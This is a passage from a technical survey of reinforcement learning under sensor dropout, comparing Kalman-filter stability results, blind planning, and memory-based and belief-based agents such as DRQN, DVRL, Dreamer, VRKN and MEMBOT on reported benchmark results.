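Huang and Dey (2007), in *Stability of Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses*, extend the analysis to bursts of failures, using the two-state chain from the previous section. They track the error at the end of each outage, when it peaks. For a single unstable quantity, the average peak stays finite under exactly the condition given in that section, a²(1 − r) < 1.

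If the readings are exact, the average error variance at the last step of an outage is 1/(1 − a²(1 − r)). The three links below are those compared in the previous section, and each delivers 62% of readings.

| Recovery probability r | Mean outage (steps) | Error variance, a = 0.8 | Error variance, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.62 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.0163 | 61 | 2.7 | No finite average |

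The third link would fail for the unstable system, but an engineer who looked only at the arrival rate would approve all three, since 62% is twice the critical rate of 31%. For the stable system, outages more than fifty times as long raise the error variance only from 1.1 to 2.7.

In systems with several linked quantities, Huang and Dey's guarantee also requires failures to be rare enough. They show that if the recovery probability meets the condition above, a low enough failure probability will always satisfy the remaining conditions.

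### Finding the best blind plan

Even when the unavoidable loss is small, an agent may not be able to find the policy that achieves it. During a blackout, the agent receives no new observations, so its policy amounts to a fixed list of actions. With five possible actions at each of 20 blind steps, there are about 95 trillion lists. A planner with working sensors doesn't have to search through them, because it can choose the best action for each state separately.

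No known shortcut works in every case. In one example, an agent faces a panel of switches and a set of rules such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on". One rule, picked at random, applies. The agent sets the switches one after another and earns a reward of 1 at the end if its settings satisfy that rule.

If the agent can see the rule, it can always earn 1 by setting one switch to satisfy it. If it is blind, it needs a single setting of the switches that satisfies as many rules as possible, and it can be sure of its reward only if some setting satisfies them all. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, the classic NP-hard problem, for which every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Planning without observations is therefore NP-hard too, even when the environment is fully known and has few states.

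If some setting satisfies every rule, the blackout causes no unavoidable loss. The agent may still lose reward because it can't find that setting in time. This planning failure counts as avoidable loss, although no known algorithm avoids it in general.

Delayed readings cause similar trouble. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Walsh and colleagues (2007) that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard in general, although nearly deterministic environments allow fast planning. Chen and colleagues' own algorithms need few episodes to learn, but the computation between episodes can grow exponentially with the delay.

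When losses are independent, planners can avoid much of this burden because long gaps are rare. In Chen and Liew's nine-state problem, a planner that considers every sequence of up to six actions after each state must evaluate 49,149 cases, which took at least 30 seconds. Their faster method fixes the best first action, discards every sequence that begins differently, and then does the same for each later action in turn. It considered 225 cases at its last stage and found the same policy in less than a second.

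Both versions stop planning after six missed readings. At ρ = 0.5 this limit is harmless because fewer than 1% of readings begin a run of seven misses. On the link with a mean outage of 61 steps, 91% of outages would last longer than the plan.

### Harmless and ruinous blackouts

How long a robot can operate blind depends on these growth rates and on how much error it can tolerate. Suppose it can recover as long as the standard deviation of its position error is at most 3, which is a variance of 9. In the example above, it passes that limit at the fifth blind step if a is 1.2, at the tenth if a is 1, and never if a is 0.8.

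Smoother ground or better motors would extend the limit, but far less for the unstable robot. If the disturbances become ten times smaller, the robot with a = 1 can go 900 steps without sensors instead of nine. The unstable robot can go only 16 steps instead of four, because its error still multiplies at every step. Reducing disturbances is therefore a poor defence against long blackouts in an unstable system. Making the system stable, for instance by having a walking robot sit down, removes the limit.

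Growing uncertainty does no harm if the agent's best action stays the same. A vehicle that has lost its position on an empty plain can keep driving north, but near a cliff it needs to know where it is. The two-state example above is the opposite case, because nothing in the environment is unstable, yet the agent loses half the reward for lack of a single fact.

The damage also depends on whether the agent can make up for a mistake once its sensors return. A robot that has wandered ten steps off course can walk back, losing roughly the time the detour takes. But when a hopper falls, its episode ends, so it loses the reward from all the remaining steps. If a 20-step blackout makes it fall at step 100 of 1,000, it loses 900 steps of reward, compared with ten if it falls at step 990.

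## Policies with memory

Most learning agents cannot compute an exact belief, but they can store part of their past and learn from reward how to use it. How much this memory helps during a sensor blackout depends on what it still holds after several steps without readings, and on whether the agent learned to use it during training.

### Stacked frames

The simplest form of memory is a window of the last k observations, which the agent feeds into an ordinary network, as DQN does with four frames. A missing observation leaves a blank in the window, but the agent can still use older readings until they are k steps old. After k missing observations in a row, the window is empty and the agent is no better off than one without memory.

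If a link has a 50% chance of losing each frame, independently of the others, a four-frame window is empty at one step in 16 and a ten-frame window at one step in 1,024. But on the link whose outages average 61 steps, 86% of outages last long enough to empty a ten-frame window. A designer can lengthen the window, but each step adds 11 inputs for the hopper, so a 100-step window would need 1,100.

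### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has no fixed window. It passes a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from each step to the next and updates it with every new observation. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, give the update rule of a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU):

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) h(t−1) + z(t) c(t).

The network computes c(t), a candidate for the new hidden state, from the observation and the old hidden state. For each element of the hidden state, the update gate z(t) has a separate value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the candidate replaces the old contents. The older long short-term memory network (LSTM) also uses gates, but has a separate memory cell as well.

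The gate depends on the current input, so a GRU with a missing-data flag can learn to keep z small whenever readings are missing. After 20 steps without readings, 82% of the old contents carry over directly if z is 0.01 at each step, compared with only 36% if z is 0.05.

If the robot keeps moving, its memory has to be updated as well as preserved. An exact belief update still applies the prediction step to the old belief when no observation arrives. A recurrent network can learn to do something similar, because the candidate state depends on the old hidden state and can usefully change it while the input is blank.

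The network also needs its past actions as input to predict where they have led. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, therefore feed each action into an LSTM together with an observation. A deterministic policy's last action could in principle be computed from its previous hidden state, but this doesn't work for a policy that acts partly at random, as most do during training.

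### State-space models

State-space models update the hidden state by a linear rule, which makes their forgetting easy to calculate. In the linear recurrent unit (LRU), the rule is

h(t) = Λh(t−1) + Bo(t),

where o(t) is the observation, B is a matrix of weights, and Λ multiplies each element of the hidden state by its own number λ. Each λ has a size below 1, so a reading's contribution shrinks by the same factor at every step. The table gives the fraction left.

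| Size of λ | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues set up their LRU with magnitudes of λ between 0.9 and 0.999, so some elements of the state decay within a few dozen steps and others last for most of an episode. An LRU's state decays at the same rate whether or not readings arrive, unlike a GRU's. Because λ is complex, an element can also rotate as it decays, which could let the policy keep track of a regular stride without any input.

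Wang and colleagues measured how long such memories last. Their agent receives one bit at the first step, then only zeros, and must name the bit at the end. They doubled the delay from one test to the next and trained each agent with PPO for ten million steps. The LRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 512 steps, and the GRU did so at up to 128.

In some networks, they also froze the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. The frozen GRU matched the trained one at 128 steps, and the frozen LRU reached 256 steps. Holding one bit through a long run of blank inputs evidently requires little training of the memory. But the bit never changes, and no action matters until the end, so the test does not show that an agent can follow a moving robot through a sensor blackout.

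Training also limits how far back recurrent and state-space agents learn to use sensor readings. It runs the network over a segment of recorded steps and adjusts the weights by tracing errors back through those steps, but only to the start of the segment. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues use 16-step segments, with an eight-step burn-in that fills the hidden state without training the weights. An error at the end of a 20-step blackout therefore can't be traced back to the last reading before the blackout. The agent may still remember that reading, but training has not directly taught it to use one that old.

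### Transformers

A transformer receives a window of recent steps and compares them with one another. It gives each step a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and combines the steps in proportion to their weights. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues argue that this process, called attention, suits missing data because the network can give a blank step almost no weight and draw on whichever earlier readings arrived. A reading from 15 steps ago can count as much as one from the previous step, but the transformer can't use it after it leaves the window unless the designer adds some other memory.

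Attention can also work across sensors within a single step. Du Plessis (2025), in *Self-attention policy architectures for reinforcement learning under partial observability*, treats the available readings as a list of variable length, so missing readings don't need placeholders. This helps when a few sensors fail, but if all of them fail, the policy has no current readings to attend to.

### Flickering Atari games

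In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) ran an early test of recurrent memory under lost observations. They replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM of the same size to make a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), which receives one frame per step instead of a stack. To create partial observability, they blanked the whole screen with probability 0.5 at each step, independently of earlier steps.

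Hausknecht and Stone tested DRQN, a version of DQN with an LSTM layer, on flickering Pong, where frames are randomly blanked out. They compared it with a DQN that received ten stacked frames. They trained DRQN on ten-step segments and set its hidden state to zero at the start of each, so both agents learned from the same length of history. DRQN averaged 12.1 points and DQN −9.9. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the LSTM had to infer this from the frames that weren't blanked out.

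Pong was an exception. Hausknecht and Stone trained both types of agent on ten flickering games. The table shows five of those games, with scores on the normal versions where they reported them.

| Game | DRQN, normal | DQN, normal | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 | −9.9 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
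| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 66 | 57 |

In the ten flickering games, DRQN did significantly better than the frame-stacking network only in Pong and significantly worse only in Beam Rider. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence had no systematic advantage over stacked frames. The simulated gaps averaged two steps, so a ten-frame window nearly always contained several visible screens, which may be why a memory that reached further back added little.

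How much flickering lowered scores depended far more on the game than on the agent. Both agents lost at least three quarters of their normal score in Beam Rider and less than a quarter in Ms. Pacman.

Recurrence did help when agents had not trained with missing frames. Hausknecht and Stone tested the best agents trained on nine normal games by making the screens flicker. Both DQN and DRQN lost much of their score, but DRQN kept a larger share on average at every level of flickering. A DRQN trained on flickering Pong improved as more screens became visible and played almost perfectly when all of them were.

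The two networks also differed in computing time. With ten steps of history, a backward pass in training took 77 milliseconds for DRQN and 27 for the stacked-frame network. A forward pass, which is all the agent needs when it plays, took 2.5 milliseconds for DRQN and 9 for the stacked-frame network.

### Recurrent agents tuned with care

Other early results favoured recurrence more clearly. In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015), an LSTM agent had to combine observations over time and infer the properties of the system it was controlling. It solved the task every time, while an agent without memory failed entirely.

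Even so, many later studies reported that recurrent agents did worse than methods built for particular kinds of partial observability. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, suspected that poor implementation was to blame. They tuned recurrent agents and tested them on the tasks that six specialised methods had used. In 18 of 21 environments, their agents learned faster and performed better by the end of training than the specialised methods.

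Many agents have an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates their return. When the two shared one recurrent network, the agent failed to learn either of two simple test tasks, possibly because the critic's training signal overwhelmed the actor's. Giving each its own recurrent network solved this problem.

The effect of other choices varied by task. On a four-legged robot that could read only positions and angles, Ni and colleagues replaced TD3, an algorithm that learns continuous actions from stored experience, with SAC, and the return rose from 311 to 2,124. On a walker with the same kind of readings, adding past rewards to the agent's input raised the return from 982 to 1,345. The choice between LSTM and GRU usually made little difference.

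Eight of the 21 environments were robots that could read either positions and angles or velocities, but never both. The tuned agents beat the specialised method in six of these eight. Quantities that are always hidden pose an easier problem than sensor dropout, as the first section explained. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same kind of test as "missing sensory data", though no sensor fails during an episode.

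These tasks need only a short memory. When Ni and colleagues cut the training history from 64 steps to five for a walker that could read only velocities, the return rose from 121 to 264. Five steps of readings may be enough to work out a hidden quantity, but five steps into a 20-step blackout, a history that short would contain no readings.

Wang and colleagues' results with frozen, random memory networks support the same conclusion. In seven robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, the frozen LRU averaged a return of 792, compared with 832 for the trained one, and the frozen GRU averaged 773, compared with 843. The frozen networks kept 92% to 95% of the return, so these tasks probably don't require much learned memory.

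*Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023) describes tests of a recurrent agent, LSTM-TD3, under temporary sensor loss. The agent combines the current observation with an LSTM's summary of a short stretch of history. It did better than plain TD3 when one or all of the readings went missing with a fixed probability. Ni and colleagues list its history length as one to five steps, so this result too concerns short gaps.

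### Telling the agent how old its reading is

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested longer gaps in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*. Their agent, DeFog, builds on the Decision Transformer, which learns from recordings to predict the next action from a given history and target return. In the robot tasks, DeFog's window covers 20 steps.

When an observation is missing, DeFog repeats the last one that arrived and adds a count of the steps since then, so the last reading stays in the window however long the outage lasts. DeFog also keeps its recent actions, which never go missing because the agent chose them. For gaps of up to about 20 steps, the window holds the last state received and every action since, which is sufficient in Chen and Liew's model. In a longer gap, the earliest of those actions drop out.

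For the robot tasks, Hu and colleagues trained DeFog on recordings with 50% to 90% of the observations removed. They tested it on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, with three training runs per setting and observations dropped independently at each step. With recordings of expert behaviour, DeFog's return on the walker barely fell when 80% of observations were missing. The ordinary Decision Transformer had neither DeFog's count of missed steps nor training with gaps, and its return fell close to zero once more than 67% were missing, so a transformer's attention was evidently not enough by itself.

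At their highest drop rate, 90%, outages last ten steps on average, and about one in seven lasts 20 steps or more. This is a much harder test of memory than flickering Atari. DeFog did not always do best. On the half-cheetah with expert recordings, a competing method designed for delayed readings outperformed it once more than half of the observations were missing. That method had learned by controlling the robot, whereas DeFog learned only from recordings.

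In one demonstration, Hu and colleagues gave a half-cheetah only its first observation, and it ran smoothly for more than 24 frames afterward, slightly longer than the 20-step window. However, a single demonstration does not provide an average return or failure rate. The half-cheetah's stride also repeats, so the agent may have continued a familiar pattern of actions without closely tracking its position.

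### Seven policies under the same failures

The most direct comparison of memory types under sensor dropout comes from Vogt-Lowell and colleagues. They trained PPO agents on four simulated robots, including the hopper, the walker and a four-legged "ant", for one million steps each and with eight random seeds. They give the number of agents as eight, but list settings for only seven:

| Type | Agents |
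|---|---|
| No memory | Plain network |
| Recurrent | GRU |
| State-space | LRU, LinOSS |
| Transformer | Standard transformer, Gated Transformer-XL, UniTS |

The sensors failed according to the two-layer model described earlier, in which each reading arrives at about 61% of steps. Memory made little difference when all sensors worked. When some failed, the standard transformer had the highest median returns, while the recurrent and state-space agents often did little better than the plain network. UniTS did poorly throughout. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest this is because it applies attention to each sensor's history separately before combining the sensors. They report returns only as plots, so the exact size of the transformer's lead is hard to judge.

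The average outage in this model lasts about 1.1 steps, and a given group of sensors is down for three steps in a row at only 0.4% of steps. The agents mostly had to fill one-step gaps, so a memory of two or three steps would usually be enough. They also faced the same failure process in training and testing, so the results don't show whether the transformer would keep its lead in longer outages.

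Vogt-Lowell and colleagues attribute the poor results of recurrent and state-space agents to the agents' memory. They argue that these networks rely on regular input, and that gaps can make the hidden state diverge or lose critical information. The failure settings make this explanation less convincing, because a GRU that can hold one bit for 128 blank steps should be able to hold a joint angle for one or two.

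Training problems may be a better explanation. Wang and colleagues trained their recurrent agents on robot tasks for 60 million steps, 60 times as many as in the comparison. Ni and colleagues raised one recurrent agent's return almost sevenfold by changing only the learning algorithm. The comparison shows that the standard transformer learned well with PPO in few training steps, but it doesn't establish that recurrent memory handles missing data poorly.

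### A bound on the lost reward

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return a policy can lose when readings go missing. They compare the actions the policy would choose from the full observation with those it chooses when zeros replace the missing readings. The bound on the loss at a single step t comes from three facts:

- Replacing missing readings with zeros changes the observation by the sum of their absolute values.
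- The policy's actions change by at most L_π for each unit of change in the observation.
- The expected return changes by at most L_Q for each unit of change in the action.

The loss at step t is therefore at most

L_Q L_π Σ (1 − mᵢ(t)) |xᵢ(t)|, summed over the readings i,

where mᵢ(t) is the mask entry and xᵢ(t) the true reading. A policy that reacts smoothly to its readings loses less, and a missing reading does little harm if its true value is close to 0.

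To bound the total discounted loss, Vogt-Lowell and colleagues average this expression over time and add an allowance for bad luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most

[L_Q L_π / (1 − γ)] Σ (1 − Aᵢ) x̄ᵢ + C [√(2τ ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3) τ ln(2/δ)].

Aᵢ is the availability of reading i, x̄ᵢ is its average absolute value, and C is the largest possible loss in one step. τ is the number of steps it takes for the earlier condition of the robot and its sensors to stop affecting their current condition, which is why long outages increase it.

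The allowance for bad luck grows with τ and soon becomes too large to be useful. Since the loss at each step is at most C, the total loss can never exceed C/(1 − γ), which is 100C at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99. With δ = 0.05, the allowance is 24C if τ is 1, but 110C if τ is 10. Ten hopper steps last only 0.08 seconds, and the effects of a stumble surely last longer. For a real walking robot, the bound is therefore probably weaker than the obvious limit of 100C.

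The bound also does not explain why memory helps, because it applies to a policy that uses only the current, masked observation and has no term for earlier readings. A small bound does not imply good performance either. A policy that always takes the same action has L_π = 0 and loses no reward when its sensors fail, but it may get very little reward even when they work.

The first part of the bound depends on availability and not on outage length, because Vogt-Lowell and colleagues assume the mask is independent of the robot's state. This assumption is reasonable if failures are independent from step to step, since the current mask then carries no information about earlier ones. When outages are long, though, a sensor that is down now has probably been down for some time, so the robot has been acting without it and may have drifted into an unusual position.

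For example, suppose a hopper's angle sensor works 90% of the time. The hopper leans by 0.05 radians on average while the sensor works and by 0.5 radians during outages, when it can't correct its balance. Its average lean is then 0.095 radians, so the missing amount in the bound is 0.1 × 0.095 = 0.0095. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, more than five times as large. The outages in the experiments were so short that the error is probably much smaller there, but the bound could seriously underestimate the loss in a long blackout.

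## Agents that keep an explicit estimate of the state

A recurrent policy learns from reward alone what to keep in its hidden state. The agents in this section also train part of the network to represent or predict the state of the environment, usually by predicting observations, and the policy acts on the result. When sensor readings stop, such an agent can keep predicting how the state changes.

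In *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) give two reasons why an explicit estimate of the state, called a belief, might help. Inferring a belief requires a model of the environment, and a network that hasn't learned such a model will probably just remember features of the past or apply simple rules of thumb. Beliefs should also generalise better than histories, because different histories can lead to the same belief. For example, a robot at a doorway needs the same next action whether it came from the left or the right, and a policy that acts on beliefs has to learn that action only once.

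### Particle filters

An exact belief update needs the transition and observation functions and a probability for every state. The Kalman filter replaces the list of probabilities with a mean and a variance, but this is exact only for linear systems with normally distributed noise. A particle filter works for a much wider range of systems. It represents the belief by K guesses at the state, called particles, and updates them in three steps:

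1. It moves each particle to a new state drawn at random from the transition function.
2. It weights each particle by the probability of the new observation in that state.
3. It draws K new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights.

If no observation arrives and dropout is equally likely in every state, all the weights are equal and the particles follow the transition function. In the corridor example from the first section, a filter with 1,000 particles would have about 512 in cell 3 after three commands without observations, 384 in cell 2 and the other 104 further back. The particles keep spreading as a blackout continues, and in an environment with many dimensions there may be none near the true state when the sensors return.

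### A particle filter that learns its own model

Igl and colleagues' agent, DVRL (deep variational reinforcement learning), has to learn its transition and observation functions. Each of its particles consists of a recurrent hidden state h, a random variable z and a weight w. At each step, an encoder network draws a new z using the old hidden state, the last action a and the new observation o. A recurrent network then updates h, and the particle's new weight is

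w = p(z | h, a) p(o | h, z, a) / q(z | h, a, o),

where h is the old hidden state. The first factor is the probability that the model gave to this z before the observation arrived, and the second measures how well the particle accounts for the observation. The denominator corrects for the encoder's use of the observation in drawing z. A second recurrent network condenses all the particles into one vector for the policy.

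The training loss adds a model term to the usual reinforcement-learning terms:

L = L(reward) − λ log[(w₁ + … + w_K)/K], averaged over time steps.

The average weight is low when the model gave the actual observation a low probability, so this term trains the agent to predict its observations. The reward also shapes the model, because the policy's training signal passes back through the particles.

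Igl and colleagues tested DVRL on the same ten flickering Atari games as Hausknecht and Stone, and compared it with a recurrent agent that used the same learning algorithm and also received one frame per step. Scores are averages over five training runs.

| Game | DVRL | Recurrent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.2 | 6.3 |
| Chopper Command | 6,602 | 5,150 |
| Double Dunk | −6.0 | −15.9 |
| Ice Hockey | −4.9 | −7.1 |
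| Frostbite | 297 | 254 |
| Asteroids | 1,539 | 1,545 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,221 | 2,312 |
| Centipede | 4,240 | 4,395 |
| Beam Rider | 1,663 | 1,801 |
| Bowling | 29.5 | 30.0 |

DVRL did significantly better in the first five games and significantly worse in only one, by a narrow margin. In further tests on Chopper Command, scores fell when Igl and colleagues used a single particle, removed the model term from the loss, or stopped the reward from shaping the model.

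Igl and colleagues also had training trace errors back through fewer recorded steps, about two on average, which hurt the recurrent agent more than DVRL. Their explanation is that a belief update goes from one step to the next, so an agent can learn it from short segments, while a network that relies on memory has to learn across the whole interval it must remember. In principle, this helps in a blackout, because an agent that has learned one prediction step well can repeat it 20 times, even if it never trained on a 20-step gap.

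In *Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations*, Ma, Karkus and colleagues (2020) also built a particle filter into the policy, but trained its update directly for decision making. They report better results than earlier methods on flickering Atari and a harder variant. An agent may therefore benefit from the structure of a filter even without learning to reproduce its observations. The gaps in flickering Atari are short, though, so neither result shows how these filters handle long gaps.

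### The recurrent state-space model

The Dreamer agents, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, use a world model, a learned model that predicts how a compressed representation of the environment changes under the agent's actions. Its core is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which splits the estimate into a deterministic part h and a random part s. Akin, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Cooperation*, write out the updates for a version with several agents. For one agent, the deterministic part is

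h(t) = f(h(t−1), s(t−1), a(t−1)),

where f is a recurrent network. The model then has two ways to obtain the random part:

- prediction: s(t) ~ p(s | h(t))
- correction: s(t) ~ q(s | h(t), o(t))

The symbol "~" means that the model draws s(t) at random from the distribution on the right. The distributions p and q correspond to the prediction and correction steps of the exact belief update. The training loss penalises errors in reconstructing observations from h and s, and any difference between p and q, so that the state predicted without the observation comes close to the state inferred with it.

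During a blackout there is no o(t), and the model has to run on its prediction alone:

s(t) ~ p(s | h(t)), then h(t+1) = f(h(t), s(t), a(t)), then s(t+1) ~ p(s | h(t+1)), and so on.

Each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. If the model predicts that a robot's foot is slightly farther forward than it really is, it makes its next prediction from that wrong position.

A Dreamer policy gets some training on predicted states, because it learns from imagined sequences that the model generates without observations. Akin and colleagues use sequences of 16 steps. But the reward is also computed from the imagined sequence, so training never penalizes the policy for the differences between the prediction and the real environment that make a robot fall in a real blackout.

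The agent can also lose track of its uncertainty. A single run of the model produces one possible sequence of states, and the variance of p at each step covers only that step's uncertainty. The agent would have to run the model many times, as a particle filter does, to estimate how far the state might have drifted since the last reading. An agent that follows one sampled sequence has the same problem as an agent in the tiger example that stores only the most probable door.

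### How model errors accumulate

Disturbances cause unavoidable error during a blackout, and a faulty model adds error that can grow at a different rate. In the earlier control example with a = 1, random disturbances partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum after n blind steps is √n. If the model is also wrong by 0.1 in the same direction at each step, it adds an error of 0.1n.

| Blind steps | Spread from disturbances | Error from the model |
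|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 |

A flaw in the model that hardly matters in a ten-step gap can cause most of the error in the state estimate during a long blackout. A learned model's errors may also grow as the gap continues, because its predictions can drift into states that were rare in its training data.

Training on data with gaps sometimes helps. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), masking a random part of the world model's input at each training step led to similar or slightly higher final scores on six tasks, with less variation, although learning was slower at first. Longer gaps gave mixed results in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026), where recurrent networks refined a conventional estimate of a robot's position. Extra training on long blackouts helped the two networks that started from a Kalman-filter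 estimate when several sensor problems occurred together. But when only the length of the blackout varied, the robot followed its path less accurately at every length tested after one of these two networks had the extra training. That network's predictions without measurements also got worse, so the training had not given it a better model.

### Whether learned uncertainty grows correctly

An estimate should become less certain with every blind step, unless the environment itself pushes the possible states together, as a wall does. This matters most when readings return, because a Kalman filter moves its estimate towards a new reading by the fraction

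P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the sensor's noise. Suppose that P has grown to 10 after ten blind steps and R is 1. The filter should move 91% of the way to the reading, which reduces the average squared error to 0.9. If it wrongly kept P at 1, it would move only halfway, and the error would be 2.75. If it overestimated P as 100, the error would be 0.98, barely above the minimum. Overestimation costs more when the sensor is noisy compared with the prediction, since the filter then copies the sensor's noise into its estimate.

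Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that RSSMs overestimate uncertainty because of how they learn from recorded sequences. A later observation can show that an earlier estimate was wrong, and a method called smoothing uses it to revise that estimate. An RSSM cannot make such revisions. If its estimate at one step doesn't fit the observation at the next, it can account for the mismatch during training only as a jump in the state, so it learns to model the environment as more random than it is.

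Becker and Neumann confirmed this on a simple linear system for which they knew the correct answer. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and trained models on them with and without smoothing. The models trained with smoothing recovered the true variance of the disturbances, while those trained with the RSSM's method, which doesn't use smoothing, greatly overestimated it and had about ten times as much error in the transition matrix.

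Missing observations make the problem worse. The estimate drifts at each step without a reading, and the whole discrepancy appears at once when a reading returns. Suppose each step adds a variance of 0.01 and a reading arrives every sixth step. The accumulated variance is then 0.06, and a model that attributed all of it to the last step would estimate that step's variance as six times too high. Smoothing can spread the discrepancy over all the steps since the previous reading.

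The overestimate also helps by keeping the model from making overconfident predictions in situations it has rarely encountered. When Becker and Neumann added smoothing to an RSSM without other changes, its agents earned less reward. They therefore designed a different model, the variational recurrent Kalman network (VRKN), which represents two kinds of uncertainty separately. It uses a Kalman filter on compressed observations to estimate the environment's randomness, and neural-network dropout in the transition network to represent uncertainty about the model itself.

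The VRKN handles a missing observation by skipping the correction step. Becker and Neumann trained Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah and a walker, and hid a random three to seven images between each one the agents saw. The agents received a flag marking each missing image. Agents with the VRKN earned significantly more reward than agents with the RSSM, especially when random noise disturbed their actions. Skipping the correction step worked no better than giving the VRKN the flag as an ordinary input.

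Both agents did better when they also received joint positions or similar readings at every step, and the VRKN kept its lead. On the standard versions of the tasks, where every image arrives and almost nothing is random, the two models performed about equally. Becker and Neumann report the returns only as plots. A more accurate estimate helps only as far as it changes the agent's actions. In another test, moving shapes hid parts of the images, and the VRKN reconstructed the hidden objects much better than the RSSM but earned only slightly more reward.

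The VRKN's design may make its uncertainty grow too slowly in an unstable system. To keep training stable, Becker and Neumann multiply each element of the estimate by a factor of at most 0.99 at each step. With constant noise, the variance of an element then cannot exceed about 50 times the noise added in one step. In the earlier example with a = 1.2, the true variance passes that level at the ninth blind step, so gaps of seven frames would hardly reveal the problem.

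### MEMBOT

Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, tested an estimator on robot arms that lose their entire observation at random steps. MEMBOT has three parts. An encoder compresses each observation, a memory turns the sequence of compressed observations into what Noronha and Liang call a belief state, and a policy network picks the action from it. They tried an LSTM as the memory, and also a version they call a state-space model, with the update

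h(t) = tanh(W_h h(t−1) + W_o o(t) + b),

where W_h, W_o and b are learned weights. The tanh function keeps every element between −1 and 1. It also makes the update nonlinear, so this is really a basic recurrent network, unlike the linear state-space models in the previous section. Its belief state is a list of numbers with no explicit measure of uncertainty.

Training has two phases. In the first, MEMBOT learns from expert demonstrations with the loss

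L = −log π(a* | b(t)) − λ log p(o(t) | b(t)),

averaged over the demonstrations, where a* is the expert's action and b(t) is the belief state. The first term trains the policy to imitate the expert, and the second trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation from the belief state. Noronha and Liang set λ to 1 in this phase and collected 60 demonstrations of 40 steps for each task. In the second phase, they trained the whole system on each task for 100,000 steps with SAC, and reduced λ to 0.1.

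The experiments used ten tasks from two collections, MetaWorld and Robomimic, but the detailed results cover three MetaWorld tasks: sliding a plate, pressing a handle and closing a drawer. Each observation contains 39 numbers describing the arm and the objects, and an episode lasts 50 steps. At each step, the agent receives either the whole observation or only zeros, independently of earlier steps. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

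| Task | Agent | 100% availability | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate-slide | MEMBOT, state-space | 95 | 45 | 9 |
| | MEMBOT, LSTM | 51 | 27 | 5 |
| | Memoryless | 46 | 24 | 1 |
| Handle-press | MEMBOT, state-space | 82 | 62 | 7 |
| | MEMBOT, LSTM | 48 | 28 | 3 |
| | Memoryless | 39 | 20 | 1 |
| Drawer-close | MEMBOT, state-space | 54 | 58 | 62 |
| | MEMBOT, LSTM | 72 | 72 | 66 |
| | Memoryless | 64 | 55 | 37 |

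Noronha and Liang claim in their abstract that MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its peak performance at 50% availability. In two of the three tasks, the state-space version kept less than a tenth of its success rate. Only drawer-close supports the claim, and there even the memoryless policy kept 59% of its success rate. Noronha and Liang suggest that closing a drawer relies on joint and contact readings that persist between visual observations. But their formula sets the entire observation to zero, so no such readings persist. A more likely explanation is that a simple pushing motion often closes the drawer whether or not the arm can sense it.

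MEMBOT's advantage on the other two tasks is large even when no readings are missing. On plate-slide, the state-space version succeeded about twice as often as the memoryless policy at full availability, though the paper confusingly describes their success rates there as comparable. At 80% availability, the state-space version kept 47% of its full-availability success rate and the memoryless policy kept 51%.

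The reconstruction loss, which makes the estimate explicit, contributed little. Removing it from the LSTM version never lowered success by more than 1.6 percentage points. An LSTM trained on only the ten latest observations also did about as well as one trained on the full history.

Long blackouts can't explain these failures, because at 50% availability only about one episode in 50 contains a run of ten missing observations. The design may be at fault, since the formulas leave out the missing-data flag and the agent's past actions, two inputs that make a memory more useful when observations are missing. Noronha and Liang also acknowledge that 100,000 training steps may have been too few.

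### When one agent loses its hearing

Akin and colleagues report a much smaller loss from missing readings. In their simulated maze, two agents have to reach a beacon together within 500 steps. One has a camera but can't see the beacon, while the other has no vision but can hear it. A shared world model combines their observations through attention, which gives more weight to the agent whose input is more useful at that moment.

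When Akin and colleagues set the second agent's audio to zero on a random half of the steps, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.2%. The first agent's camera worked throughout, so the team could always see the walls and corridors. The second agent had no usable input while its audio was off, but because the losses were random, the sound usually returned within a step or two.

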